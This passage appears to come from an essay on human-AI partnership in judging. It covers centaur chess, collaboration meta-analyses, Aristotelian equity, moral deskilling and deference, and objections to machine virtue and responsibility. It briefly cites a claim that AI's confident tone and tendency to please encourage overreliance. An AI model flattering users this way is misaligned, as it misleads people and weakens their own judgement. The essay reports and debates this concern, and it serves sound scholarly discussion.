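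Shoresh and Loewenstein ran simulations to find out how a team can exploit such differences. Maia, a program that learned only from human games and plays like a strong amateur, took the place of the human. Its partner was Leela, a program that had learned entirely by playing against itself. When the two agreed on a move, the team played it. When they disagreed, a "manager" chose between their moves. In the first experiment the partners were about equally strong. Against the same opponent, Maia alone scored 0.400 per game and Leela alone 0.352, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half. The team's score depended heavily on the manager:

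| How the manager chose | Team's score per game |
|---|---|
| At random | between 0.352 and 0.400 |
| By a strong chess engine's evaluation of the two moves | 0.501 at best |
| By training on which partner did better in which positions | 0.544 |
| By simulating how the game would continue | 0.799 |

The strongest version of the chess engine would have scored 0.942 playing for itself, but it was only a moderately good manager. Shoresh and Loewenstein suspect that it chose moves it could have followed up itself but Maia and Leela could not. The trained manager did better without seeing the two moves, because it had learned where each partner was reliable. The simulating manager couldn't be used in a real game because it needs to know how the opponent will respond. If this carries over to courts, knowing where an AI system tends to go wrong may help a judge use it better than knowing more law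 would.

The team's advantage disappeared as the machine improved. Shoresh and Loewenstein kept Maia the same and paired it with stronger versions of Leela. At the smallest gap in strength, the team still beat Leela alone with either the trained manager or the chess engine in charge, and this time it did better with the engine. At larger gaps, it didn't beat Leela alone with either of them. Results with the simulating manager showed that Maia still had the better move, but only in a few important positions, which the other managers couldn't identify. A weaker human partner may therefore still have something to contribute even after it has become impossible to tell when to follow his advice.

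The tournaments don't show when human players stopped adding strength to real centaurs. But Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, note that today's best engines play far better than Deep Blue did. They also warn that a program can improve a person's play even if the two together can't beat the program alone. Advanced chess thus supports Licklider's expectation that the partnership would last for a while, but gives little reason to think it would last for ever.

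Partnership between human and machine is harder in law than in chess. The trained manager could learn whom to trust because every game ended in a result, but hard legal cases often have no agreed answer. A chess player can also play a move he doesn't understand because the program recommends it, since he owes the loser no explanation. A judge who followed a program's recommendation without understanding it couldn't justify the ruling to the losing party.

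Law differs from chess in other ways that give the human more to do. A chessboard shows everything relevant to the next move, while the facts of a case arrive in incomplete and competing accounts, and somebody has to notice what matters. Judges also ask whether it is fair to apply a general rule to a particular tenant or patient, a question that doesn't arise in chess. They could therefore remain useful even after machines become better at working out what the rules imply.

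The centaur is also a poor model for responsibility. Ciancarini and Pareschi distinguish it from a team whose members keep separate roles. In a centaur, the boundaries between the members blur and the pair decides as a unit. This does no harm in chess, but a court needs to know which part of a ruling is the judge's.

### Evidence from other tasks

In experiments on tasks other than chess, human-machine teams have on average done better than humans alone but worse than the better partner alone. In the 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which covered 370 comparisons, teams beat humans alone by 0.64 standard deviations and fell short of the better partner by a small margin, 0.23. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI with 420 papers, almost none of which were in the first analysis. The gain over humans alone was 0.53 and the shortfall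 against the better partner was 0.35. AI agents did most of the work of finding papers and extracting results, with only small human checks, and few of the experiments measured the AI alone. Still, the pattern is the same, and there is no sign that newer AI systems have closed the gap.

The right comparison for a judge using AI depends on what the law allows. If only a human may decide, the alternative is a judge without AI, and any improvement over that benefits the parties. But if AI alone would decide more accurately, keeping the judge in charge deprives some people of a correct ruling. Defenders of partnership then have to explain what the parties get in return.

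In the 2024 analysis, human-AI combinations beat both partners by 0.46 standard deviations when the human was better alone, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better alone. One experiment shows both results with an AI that was right 73% of the time on each task. People classifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its answers.

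Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. If so, an experienced judge in a familiar field would be able to use the machine's help well, like the people classifying birds. A judge new to a field would want that help more but, like the people reading hotel reviews, would be less able to use it well.

In over 95% of the 2024 combinations, a human made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, which is also what most people have in mind for courts. Only three experiments gave the human and the machine different parts of the task in advance. Those combinations did slightly better than either partner alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the 2026 analysis, dividing the labour was associated with better results compared with both humans alone and the better partner. This correlation may reflect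 other differences between the experiments, but it gives courts a reason to try assigning different jobs to judge and machine instead of having both decide the whole case.

### Equity as a division of labour

Aristotle's account of equity, in Book V of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, suggests what jobs humans and machines could each do. He argues that laws have to be general, but that on some matters no general statement is right in every case. When a law doesn't fit a case, the judge should decide as the legislator would have done if he had known about it. Aristotle blames neither the law nor the legislator for the misfit. He compares equity to the lead ruler that builders used on Lesbos, which bent to the shape of the stone.

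Equity of this kind requires working out what outcome the rule gives and then asking whether the case calls for a correction. A machine could do the first step and the judge the second.

Theories of judicial virtue describe the qualities the judge would need. Solum divides the virtue of justice into impartiality and integrity. He understands impartiality as even-handed sympathy for everyone the decision affects, and integrity as respect for the law combined with concern for its coherence. A judge without sympathy might not notice that a rule was doing harm, and one who noticed but lacked integrity might set aside any rule that did.

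The legal philosopher Amalia Amaya puts more weight on what happens before the judge chooses. In her account, a good judge is first of all good at describing the case. Feelings help with this, since indignation can draw attention to an injustice that an indifferent judge would miss. A judge who has never thought about unequal power at work may misdescribe a case of sexual harassment, and skill in applying rules won't correct the mistake. Amaya also counts loyalty to the law among a judge's virtues.

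Amaya also distinguishes two versions of the theory. In the strong version, a decision is right because a virtuous judge would make it. In the weak version, the virtuous judge is merely best placed to recognize reasons that exist independently of the judge. The weak version allows a larger role for a machine, which might help find those reasons even if it had no virtue.

Suppose a city cancels a market trader's licence if her stall stands empty for 30 days in a row and she hasn't given written notice. The rule is meant to stop traders keeping pitches they don't use. One trader's stall stood empty for 34 days because she was in hospital after a road accident. Her brother phoned the market office in the first week, but nobody gave written notice, and the city cancelled her licence. She appeals to a court that can restore it.

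An AI system could report that the rule applies, because the stall was empty for more than 30 days, a phone call isn't written notice, and the rule makes no exception for illness. It could also find earlier decisions about notice. The judge would check this and then ask whether the city council would have wanted this result. It probably wouldn't have, because the trader never meant to give up her stall and the office knew why it was empty. He would restore the licence and explain why the rule's purpose didn't extend to her. An appeal court could then see that he had understood the rule and deliberately corrected it.

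The correction is harder if the city has already given the pitch to a man who waited two years for it and has bought his stock. An even-handed judge would sympathize with him too. The judge might let the cancellation stand, or order the city to offer the woman the next free pitch. He could use the machine to find out how often pitches become free, but that wouldn't settle whose claim is stronger.

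The two halves of the work also overlap. If the brother had sent a text message, somebody would have to decide whether a text counts as written notice. The answer depends partly on what the notice is for, so the machine's half would include questions about the rule's purpose. Stein et al. (2026) argue that language models are not yet fit for use in judges' chambers, partly because experiments on their legal interpretations give brittle and often arbitrary results. Their article came out in January 2026, and newer models may do better. But a judge who can't rely on the machine's account of the rule has to redo that work himself.

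A correct report from the machine could also hide the need for equity. "Stall empty for 34 days, no written notice" is accurate and includes all that the rule requires, but it leaves out the hospital. A judge who read only that summary would have no reason to consider a correction. Amaya's emphasis on description therefore implies that the judge should hear the parties before reading the machine's report.

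### Reasons from a machine

A judge who checks a machine's work needs its reasons as well as its result. In *Reasonable Machines*, Benzmüller and Lomfeld (2020) propose AI systems that "give and take reasons" for their decisions. They accept that how a neural network reaches a decision is hidden, and compare this with human intuition. People often decide first and find reasons afterwards, and society can accept this as long as the reasons meet its moral and legal standards.

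Benzmüller and Lomfeld would therefore add a separate component that searches formally encoded law and ethics for a justification of the network's decision. It would use explicit logic, so people could inspect and criticize the argument. A second neural network could produce the reasons instead. Its workings would also be hidden, but Benzmüller and Lomfeld think this would matter less if its reasons consistently complied with the legal and ethical standards.

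In the trader's case, this component would set out the argument from the rule to the cancellation, and the judge could see that the lack of written notice was decisive. The component would be less help with the correction. A program that checks decisions against encoded rules would mark the cancellation as justified and the restored licence as unjustified, unless somebody had also encoded the rule's purpose. Benzmüller and Lomfeld want to encode values as well as rules, which might allow the program to recognise the correction as justified. But if legislators can't foresee every case, programmers probably can't either.

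Afrouzi raises a more basic objection in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*. Even if an AI system accurately predicted a good judge's decisions, it would reach them through correlations, such as patterns of syntax in legal texts, rather than through the kind of rationale that a valid judgment needs. Finding reasons afterwards would not change how it reached those decisions.

Afrouzi objects to AI judges. The objection has less force against an AI that assists a human judge, because the ruling can rest on the judge's own rationale. But it is as strong as before if the judge accepts the machine's result and copies its reasons without thinking them through. His ruling might still be correct and well argued, but he would be like the person in Aristotle's example who produces a grammatical sentence at someone else's suggestion.

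Huan Zheng's *The Epistemological Dilemma of Algorithmic Justice* (2026) argues that trying to make law computable is a category error. Law depends on purposes, moral commitments and social context, and a computable version of it leaves out practical wisdom. Zheng sees a machine's invented citations as proof that it isn't communicating at all, rather than as a technical fault, and argues that a democratic legal system needs judges who do communicate. In Zheng's view, the machine should serve as an "epistemic foil" that helps judges carry the burden of judgement without taking it from them.

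A machine can serve as a foil by giving a judge a position to test his own against. The judge in the trader's case could write down his provisional view, read the machine's strict application of the rule, and then explain why that application is wrong here. If he couldn't explain it, he would have reason to doubt his correction of the rule. Amaya cites evidence that asking jurors to consider other views seriously makes them more impartial than telling them to be impartial does. A machine that presented the city's case might therefore do more good than one that displayed a reminder to be fair. Using a machine this way saves no time, since the judge has to think the whole case through first.

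Courts could use a machine in this way without accepting Zheng's theory. The machine's answer would only need to differ from the judge's often enough, and be right often enough, to be worth reading. The theory actually makes the foil look less useful, because judges would soon learn to ignore machine output if it had as little to do with legal reasoning as Zheng claims.

All these arrangements need judges who can tell when a rule gives the wrong result. Judges learn this partly by applying rules to hundreds of ordinary cases, which is the work they would hand over to machines first. Webb (2026) warns in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Legal Practice* that heavy use of generative AI by lawyers may reduce their practical wisdom unless the profession manages its adoption carefully.

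## The case that machine help wears away human judgement

Webb's warning about lawyers belongs to a wider argument, which philosophers have also made about soldiers, managers and judges. It has four steps:

1. People acquire practical wisdom, and keep it, by judging particular cases for themselves.
2. Machine help takes away occasions for judging.
3. People don't make up the lost practice elsewhere.
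4. So their practical wisdom declines, even if every piece of advice they receive is good.

The argument that machine help wears away human judgement gets stronger as models improve, because people have less reason to think a case through when the advice is nearly always right. Most complaints about AI advice concern its mistakes, and developers can answer those by building better models.

The claim about practice is partly conceptual and partly empirical. Practical wisdom, as Aristotle defines it, includes choosing an act for the right reasons, so nobody could acquire it just by receiving someone else's answer. Whether people acquire it through practice, and whether they lose it when they stop practising, are empirical questions. Whether machines take away opportunities to exercise judgement, and whether people find others, are also empirical questions, and the answers will vary with the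 tool, the job and the person.

Aristotle gives much better support to the claim that machine help keeps people from acquiring practical wisdom than to the claim that it makes them lose it. In Book VI of the *Nicomachean Ethics* he says that people can forget a state that consists only of reasoning, but not practical wisdom. In Book I he calls virtuous activities more durable even than scientific knowledge, and suggests this is because happy people spend their lives continuously engaged in them. A critic of AI can reply that this durability depends on constant practice. Even so, an Aristotelian has more reason to worry about a trainee than about a judge with thirty years on the bench.

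### Moral deskilling

When manufacturers adopted automated machine tools, machinists' skills lost much of their value, which sociologists called deskilling. In *The Future of Military Virtue*, the philosopher Shannon Vallor (2013) applied the idea to moral skills. In her account, an honest person must want to tell the truth and know whom to tell, when, how and how much. People learn this by telling the truth many times, at first with guidance from someone who is already honest.

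Vallor thinks soldiers learn the ethical use of force in a similar way. If automated weapons take over the decisions that give soldiers this practice, a soldier who wants to fight honourably may not know how. She thinks the risk remains even when a human supervises the weapon and can intervene.

Vallor thinks a person who loses moral skill can't be fully virtuous, because good intentions are not enough without it. Skill alone is not enough either, since someone can see what a situation requires and fail to do it, or do it for a bad reason. She also thinks the loss of moral skill would be regrettable in itself, much as people regret the decline of handicrafts even though factories supply the goods.

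Vallor (2015), in *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age*, extended the argument that machine help erodes moral skill to new media and social robots. She granted that whether a particular technology deskills people is an empirical question. Computers, for example, relieved many office workers of filing and copying and gave them more demanding work. In the 1920s some people feared that the telephone would ruin the human capacity for moral interaction, which Vallor cited as an example of moral panic. She allowed that technology could build moral skills as well as erode them, but she thought people were making little use of that possibility because neither markets nor culture encouraged it.

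Her military example has drawn two replies. Rebera and Wood (2025) argue that martial virtues still play a crucial role in ethical decisions, and cite the moral performance of drone pilots in Ukraine. This is good evidence that soldiers far from the fighting still need virtue, but weaker evidence about weapons that select their own targets, since a drone pilot still makes decisions. Hovd (2023), in *Tools of war and virtue*, thinks technology is more likely to cause ethical deskilling by changing what an institution can do than by stopping individuals from developing the right traits. For instance, if software settled most awkward cases, a court might stop holding the meetings where its judges discuss them. Each judge might still be wise, but the court would have lost a way to correct their mistakes.

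In her book *The AI Mirror* (2024), Vallor extends the worry to public life. According to *AI & relationships*, a blog post about the book, she takes the phrase "space of reasons" from the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars. People are in this space when they can hear, offer and evaluate reasons, usually with others. Vallor argues that the space for moral reasons is shrinking as people rely on opaque automated decisions. For example, if a bank's software refuses a loan without explanation, the applicant and the clerk can't argue about whether the refusal was fair, so neither gets to practise moral reasoning.

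Opacity is a less serious obstacle with chatbots, because they give reasons in ordinary language. In *The Virtuous Circle*, Gareth Davies (2026) reports that a lawyer for a major AI provider conceded that the reasoning users see doesn't explain what caused the answer. But a person can weigh an argument without knowing what produced it. The trouble is that people can also accept a chatbot's answer without weighing its argument.

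Vallor puts much of the blame on people. In a passage quoted in Comment's review, she writes that AI can devalue humanity only because people had already done so. The reviewer largely accepts her diagnosis but finds her remedies too vague to guide anyone.

### When the machine decides well

The philosophers Nir Eisikovits and Dan Feldman think something important would be missing even if algorithms made fairer decisions than people do about loans, jobs and policing. Their argument does not depend on algorithms making errors or being biased.

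Someone asked for money to help the orphans of police officers has to judge whether the request is genuine, what she can afford, what she has already given and how the cause compares with others. By giving the right amount on many such occasions, she becomes generous. Many adults practise this kind of judgement at work, often in mid-level management jobs, and employers are automating those decisions.

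Eisikovits and Feldman also compare sentencing guidelines to algorithms, because both replace a person's weighing of the particulars. Their example is Lois Forer, a judge in Pennsylvania. A man who had lost his job panicked about feeding his family and robbed a taxi driver with a toy gun. Forer sentenced him to 11 months instead of the two-year minimum, and let him work during the day and return to jail at night. He completed the sentence and found a new job. But the prosecution appealed, and a higher court insisted on the minimum, which Forer imposed before resigning.

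Forer's judgement was intact when she resigned, but she had lost the power to act on it, so her case doesn't show deskilling. A machine that only gives advice would have left her that power. The worry about advice is that a judge might keep the power for decades and gradually become worse at using it.

Better decisions by machines would help the people whom human judgement has treated unfairly, an objection that Eisikovits and Feldman call powerful. They answer that people value their own capacity to judge as well as good outcomes, so society should at least debate the trade-off. Their answer shows that people lose something through automation, but not that the loss is greater than the benefit. Somebody who has been wrongly refused a loan, for example, may not care much how the loss affects the bank manager's flourishing.

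Eisikovits and Feldman suggest that people who judge less at work may become worse at judging in private life. Optimists reply that people freed from work could develop their judgement in family life and hobbies. Eisikovits and Feldman answer that this leisure is hypothetical, and that people who have it may become passive.

The dispute depends on how far judgement transfers from one part of life to another. If it transfers easily, a manager who leaves hiring to software will stay in practice by bringing up her children. If it hardly transfers, she may get worse at hiring but no worse as a mother. Her judgement would decline generally only if she lost practice in most parts of her life at once. That was hard to imagine with software that scored loan applications, but it is easier to imagine with chatbots, because she can ask one about her staff, her children and her ageing father.

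In *Against Moral Deference*, Yang (2026) replies to Eisikovits and Feldman that machine help can improve practical wisdom. He is writing about future machines that can choose their own ethical standards, but much of his reply applies to simpler advisers. He imagines a hospital committee that allocates organs for transplant. A machine could compile the medical data, flag inconsistent records, calculate chances of survival and find similar cases. The committee could then concentrate on how to weigh quality of life against length of life, or on what is fair to patients with unequal access to care after the operation.

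In a 2026 article for the Law Society of Scotland, Corsino San Miguel similarly argues that AI concentrates the need for judgement in lawyers' work. As machines take over preparatory work, he says, lawyers are left with fewer decisions, and those that remain are sharper and more exposed.

This reply works if the machine takes only mechanical tasks and people spend the time they save on judging. A hospital might instead use the time to give the committee more cases. Finding similar cases also takes judgement, because somebody has to decide which similarities matter. A committee that never does the search itself may not notice that the machine has left out the most instructive case.

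### Taking a moral view on someone else's word

Deskilling would result from many decisions over many years. Philosophers who write about moral deference ask what, if anything, is wrong with deferring once. In a well-known example from Alison Hills (2009), Eleanor enjoys meat but has realized that eating it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking about them, she asks a reliable friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it.

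Hills allows that Eleanor may know that eating meat is wrong, but says she does not understand why. For Hills, understanding includes being able to explain in her own words why it is wrong and to reach the right conclusion about a similar case, such as eating oysters. When Eleanor turns down a steak, she does so because of what her friend said, so she deserves less credit than someone who acts for the reasons that make eating it wrong.

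Sarah McGrath, also writing in 2009, called attention to "pure" moral deference, which is accepting a moral conclusion on someone else's word. If a friend tells Eleanor how farms treat pigs and she then gives up pork, she isn't deferring in this way, because she took only the facts from her friend and drew the moral conclusion herself. People take a stranger's word for the way to the station without embarrassment, so if there are moral facts, it is puzzling that taking someone's word for them seems odd. McGrath has developed one possible explanation, that people can't easily tell who is reliable about morality because they have no independent way to check the answers.

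Other philosophers defend deference. Paulina Sliwa pointed out in 2012 that people often ask for moral advice and are often right to follow it. Someone caught up in a family quarrel may do well to trust an impartial friend, and her trust can show that she cares about acting rightly. David Enoch argued in 2014 that refusing to defer can be selfish, because a person who relies on her own judgement when her friend is more likely to be right exposes others to a greater risk of being wronged.

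Hills and Enoch can both be right, since Hills describes what Eleanor lacks and Enoch describes what she owes to other people. But Enoch's argument works best for single decisions. Aristotle counted judging what others tell us as a skill in its own right, and someone who always defers will get little practice at it and may become worse at choosing whom to trust. So even a person who only wants to avoid wronging others has a reason to keep up some practice.

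In some respects a machine is a better source of moral views than Eleanor's friend. Researchers can test it on thousands of cases to see whether its answers are consistent, although consistent answers may still be wrong. It will also keep explaining for as long as Eleanor likes, so she could question it until she understood the reasons herself and no longer needed to defer. But a machine also makes constant deference much easier, because it is always available, while a friend would eventually get tired of her questions.

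Relying on others can be part of learning to judge, and Vallor's honest person starts that way. This supports the most natural reply to the whole argument, which is that people have always learned about morality from parents, priests, teachers and novels, and few became worse judges as a result. But a reader deciding what to do about her own brother gets practice by working out how a novel applies to him, and a chatbot can do that work for her.

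A mentor could also wear away a learner's judgement, but a good one wants the learner to manage alone eventually. AI companies have less reason to want this. Webb calls generative AI an "engagement machine" because it is so expensive to develop that it needs heavy use. He suspects that its confident tone and tendency to please encourage people to rely on it too much.

Yang thinks people can use machine advice without deferring to it. He takes from Cheng-hung Tsai and Hsiu-lin Ku a distinction between deferring to a machine and heeding it, which means paying careful attention to its advice while keeping control of the decision. He adds that people can learn from disagreeing with a machine. When the two reach different conclusions, the person has to examine the machine's reasoning because she will answer for the decision. She can improve her own reasoning if the machine is right, and if it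 is wrong, she has used her judgement to find the mistake.

A conscientious person might well use a machine this way, much as a judge might use one as a foil. Like the judge, she would have to form her own view first, and in a hard moral case she might never find out whether she or the machine was right.

Yang relies on responsibility to keep people attentive. He considers an objection based on the philosopher Albert Borgmann's example of someone who comes home tired, knows that a walk would be refreshing, and watches television with a beer instead. Yang answers that moral decisions often have higher stakes than an evening walk. Some do, but people also form their habits in small matters, such as whether to correct a colleague's exaggeration in a meeting. Nobody is likely to hold them responsible for those, and accepting the machine's answer will be as tempting as watching television was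 in Borgmann's example.

Yang also gives a statistical reason for keeping humans in charge. A machine that is right 95% of the time on each judgement would get five successive judgements all right about 77% of the time (0.95⁵), and ten about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that nobody corrects them. It also applies to people, so if anything it supports relying on whoever makes fewer mistakes at each step. A person who is right 90% of the time would get all ten right only about 35% of the time.

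### Interpretive labour

A recent account in virtue jurisprudence applies the argument to judges. It uses "interpretive labour" to mean framing the question, picking out the facts that matter, dealing with conflicts between values and constructing a principled justification. Judges develop practical wisdom, integrity and courage by doing this work repeatedly, so a tool that changes the work also changes the judge, even if he remains free to decide as he likes.

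The account compares AI with two earlier reforms. Sentencing guidelines gave judges a recommended or required range of punishments. "Managerial judging" made judges responsible for moving cases along, for example by setting timetables and encouraging the parties to settle. Both reforms imposed templates on work that judges had shaped for themselves. AI would go further, especially when it supplies reasons as well as information.

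Suppose the judge in the case of the market trader who was in hospital receives a fully reasoned draft ruling that upholds the cancellation of her licence. He can still restore the licence, but he would have to spend an afternoon writing his own reasons when he could simply sign the draft. After a few hundred cases like this, he may depart from the drafts less often without ever having decided to. He will also have had less practice at explaining why a rule doesn't fit a case. A tool that only found earlier decisions about notice would leave that work to him. The account makes a similar distinction between tools that courts can safely accommodate and tools that displace the practices that make up judicial virtue.

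Critics can object that the earlier reforms changed what judges did without changing their character. American federal law provides a partial test, because the sentencing guidelines were binding until the Supreme Court made them advisory in 2005. In 2014 the legal scholar Crystal Yang reported that judges who had worked under the binding guidelines stayed closer to them after that than judges appointed later did. This is consistent with the guidelines having formed habits, though the two groups may have differed in other ways.

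She also found that differences between judges in sentencing had doubled since the guidelines became advisory. A defendant's punishment therefore depended more on which judge he got. Judges could exercise more judgement, but as a result, some defendants received longer sentences than another judge would have given them.

### The tasks that form judgement

Neither side thinks that all work improves judgement. Webb uses the philosopher Zelny's classification to separate tools that harm practical wisdom from tools that help it. A tool can displace practical wisdom by removing people from situations that call for it, or diminish it by leaving them less to judge. It can also augment practical wisdom, or create new situations in which people need it.

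Webb shows how these effects can mix through the example of legal privilege, a client's right to keep certain communications with a lawyer confidential. Software that flags documents for a lawyer to review may augment her judgement, because she is less likely to miss one. If the software also recommends whether to claim privilege, it diminishes her role in a decision that involves law, strategy and ethics. Webb expects the greatest difficulty with mid-level work of this kind. He thinks complex advice to individual clients still depends on human abilities, while firms are already automating simple tasks.

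Firms give much of this routine work to trainees, and Webb suggests that automating it could deprive them of social, ethical and contextual learning. AI could also let trainees hide how little they know. Webb presents these as open empirical questions. Trainees might learn partly by comparing cases. A trainee who has read 200 files on cancelled market licences knows what ordinary neglect looks like, so the file about the hospital stands out. If software handles the ordinary files and passes on only the unusual ones, the trainee will see more hard cases but have less to compare them with.

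Other routine work, such as formatting footnotes, probably teaches very little, and its loss need not worry anyone. Even making real decisions is not enough by itself. San Miguel argues that practical judgement grows when lawyers revisit their decisions, examine how they weighed the considerations and ask whether they would still defend the result. A trainee who works through 200 files without learning how they turned out may mainly learn to work quickly. The tasks most worth keeping for trainees are therefore those in which they make a choice that could be wrong and later find out the result.

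Yang concedes that doing the simple tasks he would hand over to machines may help people develop practical wisdom. He would restrict children's reliance on machines, but he trusts adults, who have already developed their judgement and can do the work themselves when they want to sharpen their skills. Trainee lawyers fit neither group, because they are adults who have yet to develop a lawyer's judgement. They may also have little choice about using AI. Webb points out that if lawyers with AI become demonstrably better than lawyers without it, refusing to use it will start to look like incompetence.

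Davies, who manages legal risk in Australian air traffic control, agrees that a law firm that takes work away from its juniors loses its future judgement, but he thinks firms can solve this problem. He argues that juniors can learn from the changes an experienced lawyer makes to the machine's draft. When a senior lawyer explains why a technically correct clause would be wrong for a particular client, the junior learns something that neither the machine nor a rulebook could teach.

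This could work well for the first generation, whose teachers learned law without AI. The next generation of teachers would have learned mostly by watching corrections, and might not be able to make good ones themselves. Davies also wants the machine to learn from the corrections, and the better it learns, the fewer mistakes there will be for juniors to study.

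## The case that a machine cannot share in virtue

If a machine keeps learning from experienced lawyers' corrections, as Davies hopes, its drafts may one day be as good as theirs. In *Justice Not Found*, Paar (2026) accepts that AI already sounds like a judge when it presents the facts, summarizes the evidence and states the law, but denies that it can effectively take over a judge's role. Other critics go further and say that a machine has no virtue to bring to a partnership, however good its drafts are.

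Critics give three reasons why a machine cannot share in virtue: it lacks the feelings and perception that virtue requires, it has no life of its own and so has nothing at stake, and nobody can hold it responsible. These claims are separate, though critics often combine them. A dog, for example, has feelings and a life to lose, but nobody blames it for a bite the way they blame its owner. A company has no feelings, yet courts hold companies liable. A critic who proves one of the claims about machines still has to prove the others, and each has different consequences for people who work with machines.

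### Feeling and perception

In *Can Robotic AI Systems Be Virtuous and Why Does This Matter?*, Constantinescu and Crisp (2022) read Aristotle as requiring a virtuous person to do the right thing, with the right feelings and in the right way. They argue that AI systems meet none of these requirements and can at most behave as a virtuous person would.

Ober and Tasioulas agree in *AI Ethics with Aristotle* (2024), and quote an example from Nigel Shadbolt and Roger Hampson. A soldier who defuses a bomb has courage, but a bomb-disposal robot doesn't, because it feels no pain and has no fear of death. The example is convincing because courage is a way of handling fear. Justice is less closely tied to any one feeling, so a machine's lack of feeling is a less clear reason to think it can't be just.

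Feelings might matter to justice because they help a judge notice things. Tania Sourdin and Richard Cornes, whom Afrouzi cites, oppose AI judges because, without empathy, they would respond less well to the emotions behind a case. Researchers could test this by giving a machine the market trader's file and seeing whether it points out, unprompted, that she had been in hospital. If it did, it would have done what sympathy does for a good judge, and the objection gets weaker as models get better at this.

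Feelings might also matter in themselves, because being just includes caring about the people involved. In that case a machine without feelings couldn't be just, however much it noticed or however well it performed. The philosopher Carissa Véliz holds a view of this kind. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, she argues that algorithms can't be moral agents because they don't experience pleasure or pain. She points out that when Google's VisionAI turned out to be racist, people were outraged at its designers, not at the algorithm. That reaction fits her view, but it would also be consistent with the machine having feelings and depending on its makers as much as a small child depends on its parents.

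Ober and Tasioulas base their argument more on reason than on consciousness. People can step back from any goal and ask whether they should pursue it, while in their view AI systems only look for means to goals that somebody else has set. Writing in June 2024 about models such as GPT-4, they pointed to those models' lack of common sense. Today's chatbots make fewer common-sense mistakes, and they often question a user's goal or refuse to help with it, and explain why. Ober and Tasioulas expected simulations of virtue to become convincing, and they would say that this behaviour is such a simulation. Their claim therefore doesn't depend on how a machine behaves, so new evidence of good behaviour can't refute it, but this also makes the claim less useful to a court deciding whether to use a particular system.

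### A life of one's own

In *Why machines cannot be moral*, Sparrow (2021) imagines a man, Adam, whose father, Zack, is in a coma after a car accident. If Adam tells the doctors to stop treatment, Zack will probably die, and his organs could save three people. If they do everything they can, Zack will probably live for another ten years in worse health. Zack is a philosopher who has argued throughout his career that people should do what is best for the greatest number, though he has often put his own family first. Adam doesn't know what to do, so he installs an app that accurately reproduces the advice a panel of ethicists would give. He follows the advice and sleeps well.

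Sparrow thinks Adam's reasoning is shallow. He contrasts Adam with Brian, who uses an app to work out the cost of a mortgage, and Charles, who follows a mechanic's advice about a noise in his car. Nobody would call Brian or Charles shallow, because anyone competent could solve their problems for them, but a moral dilemma belongs to a particular person. If the mechanic is wrong, Charles can tell himself that he acted sensibly on the information he had. If Adam comes to think the app that advised him was wrong, he will feel remorse for his own decision.

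The argument so far would also apply if Adam had obeyed a panel of human ethicists. To show that machines in particular are poor advisers, Sparrow uses the Australian philosopher Raimond Gaita's idea of moral authority. Some people have something to say about a father's death because of how they have lived, while others can use the same words and have nothing to say. The same remark can be profound from a wise person and banal when printed on a tea towel. Sparrow argues that a machine has no life that could show whether it understands what is at stake, and no face or body that could show a listener how serious it is. He concludes that a machine can be neither wise nor foolish, and that its advice is at best like a book's.

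Faces and bodies probably matter less than Sparrow suggests, since people find wisdom in letters from writers they have never met. But those writers had lives, and his argument is stronger on the need for lived experience. If a widow writes about the day she agreed to switch off her husband's ventilator, she can tell Adam what living with such a decision is like, and he has reason to believe her. A chatbot that wrote the same thing in the first person would be making up a past. It could still find the widow's account and show it to him, and its advice would then carry her authority.

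Sparrow accepts that some moral advice is equally good from any source. Anybody can explain how to compare the expected results of two choices, or suggest thinking about what a choice would show about one's character. He thinks such advice too often leaves people unmoved. But it may be all that someone needs. The teacher whose phone was stolen might only need to hear that she is angrier about the humiliation than the theft, and it doesn't much matter who tells her.

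Ober and Tasioulas apply a similar argument to courts. They say that even a future machine that was conscious and made its own rational choices would be an outsider to human life. It might sympathize with a defendant as people sympathize with animals, but it would not share his condition. Human judges are often outsiders too, since many have never been poor or afraid of the police. But they know what it is to be ill, to depend on others and to expect to die, and they can draw on that to imagine what they have not experienced.

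### Who answers for a decision

The criminal law scholar Luís Greco thinks responsibility is the decisive objection to robot judges. Greco (2020) made the argument in a short book in Portuguese. In an English version, *Judicial Power Without Judicial Responsibility*, he reluctantly accepts that robot judges will be possible but firmly denies that they would be permissible.

Greco concedes more than most critics do. Florio (2024) explains in *Le declinazioni della Giustizia* that Greco accepts that a machine could make good judicial decisions and thinks existing constitutions don't clearly forbid it. A German jurist had argued that only a human can be a "judge" under the German constitution. Greco replies that the argument is circular, because nobody could have had robot judges in mind when the constitution was written.

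Greco's own objection is that law links power over people to responsibility for using it. A judge who sends someone to prison has to be able to face and understand that person and take responsibility for the decision. A machine can only simulate this. It doesn't know what it is to live or to be vulnerable, so it would always be a stranger to the people it judged.

Greco doesn't think a machine's programmers could take responsibility in its place. Large programs are the work of changing teams, and probably nobody on them understands the whole program. If one programmer did, he would in effect be the judge in every case in the country, which is far too much power for one person. Ober and Tasioulas add that the officials who chose to use the system would be only distantly accountable, because they would never have considered the case of the person it judged.

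Consent is a harder problem for Greco, because a member of an oppressed minority might ask for a machine judge when every human judge in the district is prejudiced. Greco answers that injustice has extorted this consent. Such a machine might be excusable in an emergency, but a state that made it permanent would lose sight of its real task of providing fair judges. This is good advice for a government, but it gives little help to a defendant who will be tried before fair judges are available.

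Greco requires that somebody answer for the decision and that this person share the vulnerability of the people judged. He relies on the second requirement when he replies to philosophers who think free will is an illusion, and it makes his argument depend partly on the claim about having a life of one's own. A simpler version would require only that somebody can explain the decision, admit a mistake and bear the consequences. This would rule out a machine that decides alone, but allow one that helps a judge decide.

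Greco himself is stricter, and says in a note to the English version that another jurist is ultimately right not to let AI even prepare judicial decisions. He seems less troubled by routine business such as payment orders. A ban on all preparation would rule out most of the arrangements that supporters of partnership propose. The ban is easiest to defend when a judge only has to sign a complete draft, because he may then be responsible in name only. If he has already written down his own view and uses the machine to look for objections, the ban is much harder to defend.

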